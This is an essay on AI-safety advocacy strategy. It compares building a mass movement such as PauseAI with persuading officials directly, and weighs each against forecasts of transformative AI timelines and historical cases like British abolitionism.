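# How long it takes to build a mass movement, and whether AI leaves enough time

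## Two routes to AI policy and the question of time

Since 2023 a growing number of people have asked governments to restrain the development of advanced AI because they believe companies are building systems they cannot reliably control. Some ask for safety tests and reporting requirements. Others ask for a pause or freeze, which would stop the development of more capable AI until agreed conditions are met. They also disagree about whether to build a mass movement or persuade a small number of decision makers, and much of that disagreement is about time. Movements are reputed to take decades and persuasion only months, while several prominent forecasters expect AI to match the best human experts before 2030.

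An advocate with $500,000 to spend from December 2026 could train local organisers to recruit volunteers, hold meetings and build contact lists in a dozen cities, or pay a few specialists to brief legislators and their advisers on bills already before them. After a year, the specialists might have secured an amendment, while the organisers might have only some groups of thirty people who know each other and turn up. After five years, the organisers could have achieved more. Whether the advocate has five years depends on how fast AI advances, and forecasters disagree about that by more than a decade.

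### The two routes

A mass movement is a large number of people acting together, over time and in public, to make a political demand. A single march is not a mass movement if nobody stays organised afterwards, and neither is a majority in an opinion poll, because the respondents have not acted. Elite persuasion means changing policy by directly convincing a small number of officials, legislators, advisers or company leaders. Campaigners often call working through officials and institutions the "inside game" and putting public pressure on them the "outside game".

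People worried about advanced AI first worked from the inside, taking jobs at AI companies, in government and at think tanks, as Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes. Safety advocates inside regulatory bodies championed some of the requirements in the EU's AI Act of 2024, including transparency and red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its faults). Public protest came later and was small. A handful of activists in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike against superintelligence, targeting companies rather than governments. One of them, Michael Trazzi, spent a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices because he had decided that a one-day protest puts no real pressure on a company.

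Lobbying by volunteers lies between the two routes. Like a professional lobbyist, a volunteer meets a legislator's staff in private, but the volunteer's influence comes from belonging to a constituency, meaning voters whom politicians can see and count and who will remember how those politicians acted on the issue. An organisation can begin this work with a few dozen people, long before it could hold a mass demonstration. Because volunteer lobbying shares features of both routes, it is hard to classify, and this affects the argument about speed. A law won this way is evidence that movements can work quickly if the volunteers count as a movement, and otherwise that persuasion can.

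### When the clock starts and stops

How long a movement takes depends on where the measurement starts and ends. It can start when someone first proposes the idea, when the first organisation forms, or when large numbers of people first act. It can end at any of three results. Agenda means that officials must respond to the issue. Decision means that a binding measure passes. Enforcement means that authorities apply the measure and it survives court challenges and changes of government. A lead time is the span from the start of organising to one of these results.

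An invented example shows how widely the figures can vary. In 1970 a doctor publishes a pamphlet calling for a ban on a toxic paint. Parents found a campaign group in 1985, and 50,000 people march in 1990. The government opens an inquiry in 1992, and parliament passes a ban in 1994. Manufacturers fight the ban in court until 2000, when the judges uphold it and inspectors begin to close factories.

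| Clock starts at | Agenda (1992) | Decision (1994) | Enforcement (2000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First idea (1970) | 22 years | 24 years | 30 years |
| First organisation (1985) | 7 years | 9 years | 15 years |
| First mass action (1990) | 2 years | 4 years | 10 years |

Someone who thinks movements are fast can truthfully say that this one took 2 years. A historian of the campaign group would say 9 years, and a sceptic would say 30.

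Real disputes follow the same pattern. Joseph Miller, who leads the campaign group PauseAI UK, told Transformer that British abolitionism should give AI campaigners hope because it changed the public's mind very quickly. According to the same article, it took two decades from the founding of the abolitionists' committee in 1787 to the Act of 1807 that prohibited the slave trade, and three more until the full abolition of slavery. The article describes this as too slow for anyone who thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, is imminent. Both statements can be true, because Miller is referring to the time it took to change public opinion rather than the law.

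Elite persuasion should be timed the same way as a movement. When its advocates say it takes months, they usually count from the first briefing to the decision. That leaves out enforcement and the years an adviser spent earning the trust that got the meeting. A movement will always look slow by comparison if people time it from its first pamphlet to its last court case.

For the advocate with $500,000, the useful figure is the time from December 2026 to a result, because the idea of restraining AI is already old and organisations for it already exist. The result needed depends on the demand. A pause needs enforcement, because a statute that no one applies does not stop a company from training its next model. For smaller demands, getting the issue onto the agenda may be enough, if officials or companies change course simply because the subject has become hard to avoid.

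### When forecasters expect transformative AI

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. People with short timelines, as the term is used here, expect it before 2030. Few forecasters give a date for exactly this event, however. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) separates several events that people date when they talk about timelines, including the development of a system with certain capabilities, its effects in the physical world, and a point of no return after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. The point of no return is the deadline for both movements and persuasion. Most published forecasts date a capability, and the point of no return might come before that date or well after it.

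The figure people cite most often is a measurement rather than a forecast. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, calls it the time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted chance of success is one half. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that this length now doubles about every 3.6 months, a pace of roughly tenfold growth in a year. It stood at about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

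None of this gives a date when AI will take over a given kind of work. METR warns that even a horizon of a full working day would not mean AI can automate all jobs. The test tasks are tidy and have clear success criteria, and the human times are those of a capable newcomer, who lacks an experienced employee's background. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse in the November tests on tasks that call for judgment. The models had to design new evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful.

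ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. With a doubling every 3.6 months, that error would move a deadline by little more than four months. Naam (2026) raises a larger challenge in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares horizons estimated on METR's scale with data on real work inside two AI companies. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times what OpenAI's data showed and 41 times what Google's showed. If that gap stayed constant, it would delay any given milestone by about a year and a half. Naam argues that the gap is widening, in which case the delay has no fixed size and the trend is a poor guide to the deadline.

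Other forecasters do name dates, and the nearest are for the automation of AI research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its automated ones. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%. Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is now progressing about twice as fast as it did historically, mostly because of AI. Mowshowitz accepts much of this but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

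These estimates change quickly. Less than three months before the November update, the most bullish member of the group, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had already moved his median for a lesser milestone, the full automation of coding, from late 2029 to mid 2028. An advocate who bases a five-year plan on one such forecast should expect the forecast to change several times before the plan is finished.

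A broader milestone is AI that is at least as good as the best human experts in every field. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Patel (2026) expects this by 2030 and thinks 2027 is plausible. Earlier in the year, Patel would have estimated most of a decade, but changed position largely because of progress in mathematics, where AI went from unreliable addition to solving famous open problems in about three years. Critics reply that AI has proved theorems but has not shown that it can ask deep questions or open new fields. Patel answers that AI companies need little theory and instead need someone to try a great many ideas and keep whatever makes training more efficient, which is closer to what current models do well. This answer is reasonable, but the failed evaluation designs are evidence against it, because AI research also involves designing good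 tests.

Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation. This is later than the 2030 date partly because the two dates refer to different events. AI could outdo every expert while people still did much of the world's work. Erdil also gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own improvement, will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, which would put the deadline within about two years. Kokotajlo puts the chance of this above 50%.

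Erdil traces the gap to the question of whether AI researchers can keep accelerating progress when the supply of computing power and data stays roughly fixed. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the evidence from Anthropic is a strong reason to think that AI will soon automate AI research, but a weaker reason to think that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. A twofold speed-up rules out the view that computing power was already the binding limit, but it could still become the limit later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, sees a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year.

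Christiano's estimate and the AI Futures Project's date for a superhuman researcher both assume that nobody slows down, so they describe what happens if advocates of restraint fail. A modest early restriction would push the dates back and give slower kinds of politics more time to work.

### Four claims in dispute

How the advocate should spend the money depends on four claims, and people who agree on one often disagree on the next.

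The argument that a movement would come too late assumes that movements are slow. People who think a movement can be ready in time reply that much of the work can be done before the public is paying attention. The historical record can support either side unless each movement's length is given with the starting point and the result used to measure it.

A briefing can persuade an official to change their vote within weeks, but an advocate who wants a binding limit on AI also needs the limit to outlast the officials who agreed to it.

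How much speed matters depends on how close the deadline is. If the point of no return comes in 2027, almost no new organisation of either kind has time to mature, but if it comes in 2040, a nine-year lead time is short enough.

There is reason to doubt the last claim, that each route works without the other. British abolitionists combined a campaign aimed at lawmakers with growing popular support, and Transformer suggests this as a model for AI. People who brief legislators today also face Leading the Future, a network of political funds that launched with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour the AI industry's agenda and oppose those who do not. If legislators will defy these funds only when voters are watching, the months of persuading legislators can begin only after years of organising voters.

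## The case that a movement would come too late

Someone who wants the advocate's $500,000 to go to the specialists rather than the organisers can set out the argument in five premises:

1. A movement needs many years to win binding policy. (About time.)
2. A few people already hold the power to make the important decisions. (Not about time.)
3. Specialists can reach those people and change what they do within months. (About time.)
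4. The point of no return is only a few years away. (About time.)
5. Money and skilled people are scarce, so a movement uses up what persuasion needs. (Not about time.)

The conclusion is that advocates should use their money and people to reach the few decision-makers. Critics of movement building usually defend only one or two of these premises, and some people who accept the premises about time still want a movement.

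### Slow movements and a near deadline

If a movement dating from PauseAI's formation in 2023 took nine years to get from its first organisation to a binding law, as the invented campaign against toxic paint did, it would win that law in 2032. That is two years after a 2030 deadline and five years after a 2027 one. A campaign as long as the British abolitionists' would finish even later.

In *The current AI strategic landscape*, a lifelong campaigner for economic equality and lower emissions compares the fight over AI to the one over climate change, with experts and the public on one side and companies and governments on the other. At best, the writer says, such fights go slowly, and there is probably no time for that. Yet the writer still wants a movement that engages everyone. Someone who believes that movements are slow and the deadline is close may still have reason to build one if nothing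 else looks likely to work.

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by the research group Forethought, gives a more general reason to avoid slow work. The paper, which Forethought calls a rough research note, compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Outreach to students is worth much less in the 2027 world, and so is backing candidates for junior offices, because they need years to reach posts that matter. Detailed plans that use existing techniques are worth more. Training organisers who will later train others resembles student outreach, because most of the benefit comes several years after the spending.

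In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (2026), PauseAI leaders da Rui and Fournes describe sceptics who think nobody can build a movement strong and disciplined enough to win an enforceable international pause. The sceptics argue that companies and states have powerful reasons to continue, the public has barely noticed the problem, and little time may remain. Da Rui and Fournes reply that PauseAI has already done a meaningful share of the work, with groups in more than 15 countries, on less than $600,000 since 2023. Fournes is more than 80% confident that ten times the resources would produce a large and effective movement in under two years. Even if that is right, the estimate covers only the time needed to build the movement, not the time needed to win the enforceable pause that sceptics doubt it could achieve.

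### Why present office holders might matter most

If the point of no return comes before January 2029, Donald Trump will be president when it does. The Congress elected in November 2026 will sit until the same month. On that timeline, the last federal election that could change who decides has already happened, so a movement would have to persuade the people already in office rather than elect sympathetic ones.

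Lintz (2025) made much of this argument in *The Game Board has been Flipped*, soon after Trump took office. Lintz saw a solid chance that AGI would arrive during that presidency and advised people to heavily discount any plan that needed several years. Lintz recommended engaging more closely with the administration and making proposals that would suit Republicans, but also listed building a mass movement as useful work, and so did not think a short deadline ruled one out.

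The events around Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, show how few people it can take to change AI policy. In ChinaTalk's *How AI becomes a political crisis* (2026), Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, describes how banks worried about cyberattacks contacted the Treasury, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent became heavily involved in AI policy. An administration that had publicly committed to leaving AI alone then intervened forcefully. But the officials were reacting to an alarming model, and Leicht thinks it was largely chance who got scared first. He also thinks the resulting policy is too narrowly suited to hacking. Early access to a model lets defenders repair their software, but nobody can stockpile vaccines against every pathogen that a later model might help someone design.

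How quickly specialists can persuade officials without such a shock depends on why the officials have not acted. Alfour (2026) argues in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* that most policymakers have never heard of the risk of extinction from AI. Alfour devised the Direct Institutional Plan, a campaign by the advocacy group ControlAI to address that risk. If ignorance is the obstacle, a one-hour meeting can remove it, but self-interest takes longer to change. Leicht wrote in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, before the midterm elections, that passing an AI law in the Congress then sitting mostly depended on winning over Democrats, who could expect better terms and more of the credit if they waited for the next Congress. Better information about AI would not have removed that reason to wait.

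A constituency can also influence people in office without replacing them, since a senator who faces voters in November 2028 has reason to listen to them in 2027. Leicht told ChinaTalk that he expects politicians in both parties to act in 2027 because they will not want to enter another campaign having done nothing. But local groups that start training in December 2026 would have only months to use this influence before the deadline. And it would not extend to some of the most important people, since Trump cannot run again and Bessent holds an appointed post.

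The post *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* takes the opposite view, that the next president will matter a great deal. It says the time to find or convince candidates is between now and the end of 2027, and argues that job losses, insecure software or fear of losing control of AI could make the next administration behave quite differently from this one. Courting the present administration can also make it harder to work with the next. Leicht, in *The Real Sycophancy Problem* (2025), warned that groups that strained to match the politics of the day would lose credibility later.

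### Leicht's objection to a popular movement

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), Leicht objects mainly that a popular movement would distort the issue and use up the credibility that experts have earned. These objections have little to do with speed, since either problem could arise whether transformative AI arrived in 2028 or 2060.

The distortion begins with the demands, which are hard to change because members judge a movement by whether it wins what it asked for and can see a change of demand as a betrayal. But experts keep revising their views on which AI rules would help. Leicht gives the example of a movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, or around a fixed limit on the computing used to train a model. He thinks either demand would be basically unworkable today. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to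 car design to speed limits because anyone could look up the number of deaths. AI campaigners have no such number to show their members when they want to change demands.

He also expects more popular causes to take over the movement, and PauseAI's experience gives some support for this. In the comments on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a founding director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other grievances against AI. The director adds that volunteers keep their message to politicians focused on extinction. A small group can manage that, but it would be harder with 100,000 members.

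Leicht told ChinaTalk that such a coalition could get its law passed and still fail. People who fear for their jobs want AI out of workplaces, and a ban on deployment would satisfy them. But companies could obey the ban and keep building more capable models for their own use. Leicht thinks the worst dangers come from these internal models, because someone could steal one or its developers could lose control of it.

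Another commenter on the PauseAI post passed on a related worry, raised in a group chat, that skilled political operators would take control of any public pressure a movement created. For instance, AI companies might get seats on the panel that decides which research may continue, then block their rivals' research and continue their own. Someone in the chat preferred private diplomacy, which may be harder to take over. The commenter found the worry useful but still supported campaigning for a global stop.

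By 2026 Leicht had extended his argument to public attention in general. In *Seductive Salience*, he writes that a popular movement for a pause "seems doomed to fail". He asks the industry and its critics to keep AI safety out of election campaigns for now, so that present officials can finish a body of work before the next presidential election. This is the closest he comes to an argument about time, but his concern is still the quality of the law, because he believes legislators can write precise rules only while the issue gets little public attention. He concedes that some measures, such as large-scale redistribution to people who lose work to AI, will never pass without that attention, and that public anger is effective at stopping bad bills.

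Leicht's point about outdated demands is most persuasive against a movement for detailed regulation. A call to stop building more capable AI will not become outdated as fast as a limit on computing power, although someone must still define "more capable". Da Rui and Fournes say they would drop the demand for a pause if a better way to prevent catastrophe emerged, but they also say a movement needs one clear demand. If they changed it, they would have to persuade thousands of people who had joined for the pause to campaign for something else.

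### What a young movement costs at once

A movement that won't have real power until 2032 can still damage its cause in 2027. At first it has few votes to offer a legislator, while opponents can already use it to discredit anyone who shares its concerns. This matters more when the deadline is close, because the movement may not gain enough votes by then to make up for the damage.

Leicht's main example is Congress's 2025 attempt to stop states from regulating AI, which 99 senators voted to strike down. He believes they did so because the opposition looked like genuine public feeling. If AI safety donors had organised it, supporters of the measure could have dismissed it as astroturf, a manufactured campaign posing as a spontaneous one, and politicians might then have discounted the real concern as well. This is a guess, but Leicht offers some support for it. He reports that senior officials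 were already tracking AI safety money and dismissing much of the advice they could link to its major donors.

Experts could suffer too. Leicht accepts that radical groups sometimes help moderate ones, as long as people can tell them apart. He doubts people could do so here, because the protesters and the policy organisations would probably share funders.

An attack in April 2026 showed how easily people can connect a campaign group with violence. Police arrested a 20-year-old man after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The suspect had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat over the previous couple of years, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026). PauseAI condemned the attack and all other violence, but news coverage had already linked it to the suspect. The article does not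 report that any legislator turned an expert away as a result, so the extent of the political damage is unknown.

The premise that money and people are scarce certainly holds for a single advocate, who can spend each dollar only once, but less clearly for everyone worried about AI as a group. If AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, Forethought expects a shortage of skilled people rather than money, because nobody could train staff and start projects fast enough to use tens of billions of dollars well. In mid-2026, by contrast, da Rui and Fournes wrote that volunteers were joining PauseAI faster than the federation could absorb them, and that about $1 million a year would let it grow as planned. A large donor could pay for that without cutting anyone's lobbying budget. Lobbying and movement-building would still compete for a few people, such as well-known scientists whom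 both legislators and crowds will listen to.

Movement advocates reply that experts cannot keep AI out of politics by staying quiet. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that the constituencies that have organised will shape the law. Da Rui and Fournes add that a legislator convinced by a briefing may still do nothing until enough voters care.

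### What would make the case fail

The case fails if a movement can win the result it needs before the deadline. That could happen if the groups founded since 2023 have already done the slowest part of the work, if the deadline falls in 2040 rather than 2028, or if an early restriction delays the deadline.

The case also fails if persuading officials is not quick. If officials agree in private and then wait for voters, or pass a limit that their successors repeal, months of briefings have not produced a lasting limit. And there is no need to choose between persuading officials and building a movement if donors can fund organisers without taking money, people or credibility from the specialists.

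## The case that a movement can be ready in time

People who favour a movement argue that persuading officials may not be enough, because an official can agree with a briefing and then do nothing. In February 2026 PauseAI held a conference at the European Parliament in Brussels, where Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian member, agreed with the group's position but asked for more public support. Da Rui and Fournes based much of their case for a movement on responses like hers.

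If many legislators are in Bricmont's position, advocates need a movement even if it is slow to build, so they have to find ways to speed it up. Movement builders propose either growing an organisation devoted to AI whose members train one another, or enlisting existing unions, faith groups and campaign groups.

### Why officials who agree may still wait

A legislator who acts on AI risk opposes an industry that her own government may be courting. She also acts before her colleagues do, and without any request from her voters. Fournes, who used to work in quantitative finance, compares her to a fund manager. Clients forgive a manager who loses money when the whole market falls, but they leave one who loses money when others don't. A visible constituency makes it safer for the legislator to act because she is no longer acting alone.

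Da Rui and Fournes take their account of what politicians notice from the sociologist Charles Tilly, who listed worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. On this view, specialists supply the argument, but even a clumsy letter from a voter helps because it shows that someone cared enough to write.

Opinion polls alone don't send this signal. An Australian volunteer who commented on da Rui and Fournes's post recalled a politician's staff saying that no constituent had ever raised AI with them, although surveys showed widespread concern. In Tasmania, a single letter from a volunteer got a meeting. The first few voters to contact a politician can therefore have an effect within weeks, though passing a law takes much more than a meeting.

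Bricmont's answer is weak evidence on its own, because the people who reported it were raising money to build the public support she asked for, and asking for more support can be a polite way to refuse. At the same conference, Brando Benifei, one of the two members who steered the EU's AI Act through the Parliament, was more encouraging. He suggested extending the code of practice for general-purpose AI towards conditional limits on development beyond certain capability thresholds. He had no mass movement behind him, so some legislators will evidently do more than agree in private after hearing the arguments.

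Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, argued in 2026 that the bottleneck in AI policy is a lack of political will, not of ideas. Companies and governments have not adopted safety measures that experts already recommend, so another research paper would add little. The argument resembles PauseAI's, but Segerie mainly wants to expand elite persuasion, with more advocates regularly meeting the few hundred or thousand people who make and enforce policy. In a comment on da Rui and Fournes's post, Segerie agreed that a movement would help but doubted that officials always need voters behind them. Segerie cited the "Fable ban", a US executive action against one of Anthropic's models that no visible constituency had demanded.

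Fournes conceded in reply that officials sometimes act without public pressure. He defended a narrower claim, that present incentives do not lead governments towards a binding, lasting and international pause. Such a pause would restrain a powerful industry and the governments' own ambitions, and a new president can lift a ban as quickly as the last one imposed it. The narrower claim is more convincing, but it allows that specialists may be able to win an emergency order or a testing requirement without a constituency. They would probably need one to win a pause that survives a change of government.

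### Growing an organisation that trains its own organisers

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. According to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), PauseAI's largest funder is the Future of Life Institute, whose open letter that March inspired the group's name. PauseAI plans to grow by having organisers train other organisers, so that its growth does not depend on how many staff it can hire. Da Rui and Fournes credit the idea to Ella Baker, who built parts of the US civil rights movement this way.

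In the German chapter, for example, a full-time volunteer finds a possible leader in a new city, travels there to help with flyers and a first event, and then brings the new group into a monthly call with the others. The national chapter keeps the group going if its leader has to leave.

A movement could grow quickly if its organisers train new ones, but dropouts could stop that growth. In an invented example, ten organisers each train one new organiser every six months, and at the end of each period some share of all the organisers, old and new, drops out.

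| Share that drops out every six months | Organisers after two years |
|---|---|
| None | 160 |
| One quarter | 51 |
| One third | 32 |
| One half | 10 |

If half drop out each time, the organisation is no bigger after two years of training. Da Rui and Fournes admit that early groups sometimes collapsed when one or two main volunteers became busy or moved away, but they don't give a figure for how many organisers stay. They do show that a single step can be quick. People who attended a training conference in Brussels in early 2026 founded PauseAI Belgium within weeks.

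Da Rui and Fournes base their ideas about who will join and stay on research into earlier movements. By their summary, David Snow and colleagues found in 1980 that people mostly join movements through someone they already know. In 1986 Doug McAdam published a study of applicants to Freedom Summer, the dangerous 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. All the applicants believed in the cause, but some withdrew before the campaign began. Friendships with other participants and earlier organising experience were better predictors of who went than strength of conviction.

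The sociologist Damon Centola argues that people take up costly or controversial behaviour only after repeated contact with several people they trust, a pattern he calls "complex contagion". A nurse might sign a petition after one message from a distant acquaintance, but she may need to see three friends criticise AI before she does so in front of colleagues who find the subject embarrassing. So one enthusiast who moves to a new city can spread a petition there, but a committed group needs several people who know each other.

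This research is the best-supported part of PauseAI's plan, but it explains how people join and offers little evidence about how fast a movement can grow. It may even suggest slow growth, because a young organisation has few friendships to recruit through and repeated contact takes longer than a broadcast. McAdam's applicants had already volunteered, whereas PauseAI must first interest people in a danger that most rank low. Transformer cites a 2025 Seismic poll in which existential risk came last among concerns about AI in every demographic group.

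PauseAI's leaders rely on both training and what Mark and Paul Engler, in a 2016 book on nonviolent revolt, call the moment of the whirlwind to produce a mass movement. In such a moment, a trigger event brings in far more people than the movement has regular members, and the movement can briefly win demands that had seemed impossible. Organisers have to be trained before the event. If a failure of AI systems shut down hospitals and 50,000 people looked for a group to join that week, 30 trained organisers could not find useful work for them all, but 1,000 might.

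The Englers' idea is a rule of thumb for organisers, and nobody can schedule a trigger event. Histories can easily leave out movements that prepared for a trigger event that never came. PauseAI has used its rapid-response system once, when Anthropic released Mythos. Volunteers said the group's message helped them understand the news and explain it to others, but da Rui and Fournes do not report a rise in membership or in pressure on politicians.

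The estimates of how quickly a movement could be built come from people who were raising money. Fournes confidently forecasts an effective movement in under two years, or by mid-2028, given ten times the resources. The same post also gives two to three years for reaching "critical mass", or between mid-2028 and mid-2029, without specifying how many people that would take. PauseAI had spent less than $200,000 a year on average, so ten times as much would be nearly $2 million a year. The advocate's $500,000 would pay for about three months at that rate.

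When the post appeared, PauseAI had enough money to last until October 2026. Fournes later reported a donation that should add two months, and said the group would go back to relying on volunteers if the money looked likely to run out. The leader of a group with so little funding has reason to sound confident. Fournes also has relevant experience from two years building PauseAI France, though that is one national group and not an international movement.

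PauseAI is also limited by where it works. It has no organised presence in China, and a separate organisation, PauseAI US, campaigns in America. One commenter who admired the strategy had not donated for this reason, and guessed, without evidence, that a treaty was three times as likely to succeed if American policymakers started it rather than Australian ones. A director of PauseAI Australia replied that many governments together could push the US and China towards a treaty. That would require movements in several countries to mature at about the same time.

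### Borrowing organisations and grievances

If people join movements through those they already know, it makes sense to start with groups whose members know each other. A nurses' union, for example, has members, local branches, staff and contact lists. An AI campaigner who persuades its leaders gains the use of an organization that would take years to build.

Alex McCoy of Humans First told Transformer that AI safety advocates will never match the industry's power unless they ally with constituencies that have power of their own. He expects the protests that matter to be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He calls these issues symptoms of a disease, which he identifies as a small group of unaccountable billionaires and executives, and says people worried about extinction are fighting it too. He wants the people AI has already harmed to be at the centre of the movement because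 he thinks they will fight hardest.

John Sherman, a former television producer and president of the AI Risk Network, worries mainly about extinction but thinks campaigners must take "side roads" to raise the subject. He wants ordinary people to talk about AI in their own communities instead of leaving it to outsiders who don't speak their language. Da Rui and Fournes partly agree. They expect their movement to grow faster once people see that AI threatens their own interests, not only those of future generations, and they say that movements of people defending themselves have usually done better than movements on behalf of others.

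Irreplaceable, an American campaign group, shows that a new group can organise protests quickly by drawing on existing networks. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions founded it, and it launched in August 2026. By 20 October, ten weeks later, it had organised rallies in 50 cities and college campuses, as KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reports, although only about two dozen people came to the one outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco. PauseAI took almost three years to run its first campaign across 12 national groups, but the two achievements are not equivalent, because a day of rallies is much easier to organise than a lasting local group.

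Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* names partners including National Nurses United, the Women's March, the consumer group Public Citizen and the Sunrise Movement, a youth climate organisation. Sunrise was already campaigning on AI. Common Dreams describes actions in more than 20 states during Congress's August recess, and Sunrise's director complained about data centres, lost jobs, pollution and the industry's political spending.

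Borrowing can also cross party lines. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) describes a declaration of shared principles on AI that faith groups, conservative media figures, labour unions and progressive organisations issued in March. Signing is easy, however, and does not commit an organisation to asking its members to march or change their votes.

Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* calls for the group to build its base in 2026, bring together a coalition in 2027 and make AI an unavoidable issue in the 2028 election. In 2029 it would press a new president and Congress to act within their first hundred days, with binding rules in place by 1 January 2030. The lead time from launch to decision would be under three and a half years, compared with nine for the invented paint campaign.

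The coalition is ahead of schedule. The walkout page listed 18 partners at first, and Irreplaceable later added four more. But the timetable is what a campaign hopes to achieve, and more money or partners cannot bring the 2028 election forward. If the point of no return comes in 2028, the plan fails even if every step goes well.

### What borrowing costs in control

A campaign that relies on other organisations' members cannot decide alone what those members will demand. Irreplaceable has three aims, which it calls a say, a stake and a slowdown. The first is public control over how AI is used, the second is a fair share of the economy, and the third includes existential risk. Yet the coalition made a freeze the central demand when it called its walkout, so Leicht's fear that borrowing members would push the most ambitious demand aside does not always hold.

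The coalition will face a harder test when someone offers it a deal. Suppose that in 2029 Congress offers job protections and strict limits on data centres if the campaign drops its demand for the freeze. A nurses' union could accept and reasonably tell its members that they had won. A campaigner who joined to prevent human extinction would have gained very little, and most of the marchers would leave with the union.

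A dedicated organisation is better protected against this. PauseAI's chapters adopt a shared charter and use the group's name under a licence that the international team can revoke. Irreplaceable has no such power over a union. But even a single messenger can be hard to control. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, parted with Sherman little more than two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the labs down. He later said he regretted the language.

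Even PauseAI loses some control when it works with others. It held its February 2026 London march jointly with Pull the Plug, a group whose founders include a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* reports that Pull the Plug has its own demand, legally binding citizens' assemblies. Da Rui and Fournes say that people who came because of present harms settled on a pause on their own during the closing discussion.

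A marcher disputed this in the comments, writing that people sat at tables of about eight and listed their worries, and that the organisers had agreed on the demand for a pause before the march began. The marcher said extinction came up because some people already believed in the danger, and did not think anyone had changed their mind. Nobody reports having asked participants for their views before and after, so the dispute is hard to settle. The dispute matters for Sherman's approach, which works only if enough people who join over jobs or data centres later come to support limits on dangerous AI.

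PauseAI has started to take the same indirect approach. Its campaign "AI is not just coming for your job" uses fear of unemployment to start a conversation about catastrophe, and in France it brought in six partner organisations.

Da Rui and Fournes argue, drawing on the movement strategist Bill Moyer, that losing control of the demand matters less if someone else looks after the text of the law. Moyer thought lasting movements need people in four roles. Citizens make concern about the problem normal, change agents organise those citizens, reformers turn the pressure into policy, and rebels force the issue onto the agenda through defiance. He held that a movement tends to stall when one role is missing or crowds out the others. Da Rui and Fournes see PauseAI as a change agent and policy organisations such as ControlAI as reformers, so the inside game and the outside game need each other.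 Segerie, who works on the inside game, agrees, and says PauseAI France could publicly challenge a prominent AI sceptic in a way that a think tank like CeSIA would have found difficult. Da Rui and Fournes call Moyer's scheme a practitioner's heuristic rather than a law. An advocate can't use it to decide how to divide $500,000, but it is a reason to find out which role is missing before choosing between the specialists and the organisers.

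## Movements that took decades

British campaigners against the slave trade won mass support in about five years, then needed another fifteen to get a law. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK takes hope from how quickly support grew, but people who think an AI movement would come too late can point to the wait for a law. An AI campaign would face the same long wait only if it met obstacles similar to those that delayed the law in Parliament.

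### Five years to win the British public

Quakers sent Parliament its first petition against the slave trade in 1783, but the organised campaign began in 1787, when a mostly Quaker group founded the Abolition Committee. The founders wanted to end slavery itself and chose the trade as a more realistic first target. The historian Walvin's *Abolishing the slave trade* describes how the Quakers gave the campaign a ready-made national network, with publishers, writers and beds for travelling speakers. Within weeks the campaign was distributing tens of thousands of tracts.

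The issue reached the agenda one year after the movement first organised. According to UK Parliament's *Key dates*, the prime minister, William Pitt, told the Commons in 1788 that he intended to raise the slave trade, and Sir William Dolben introduced a bill to regulate it.

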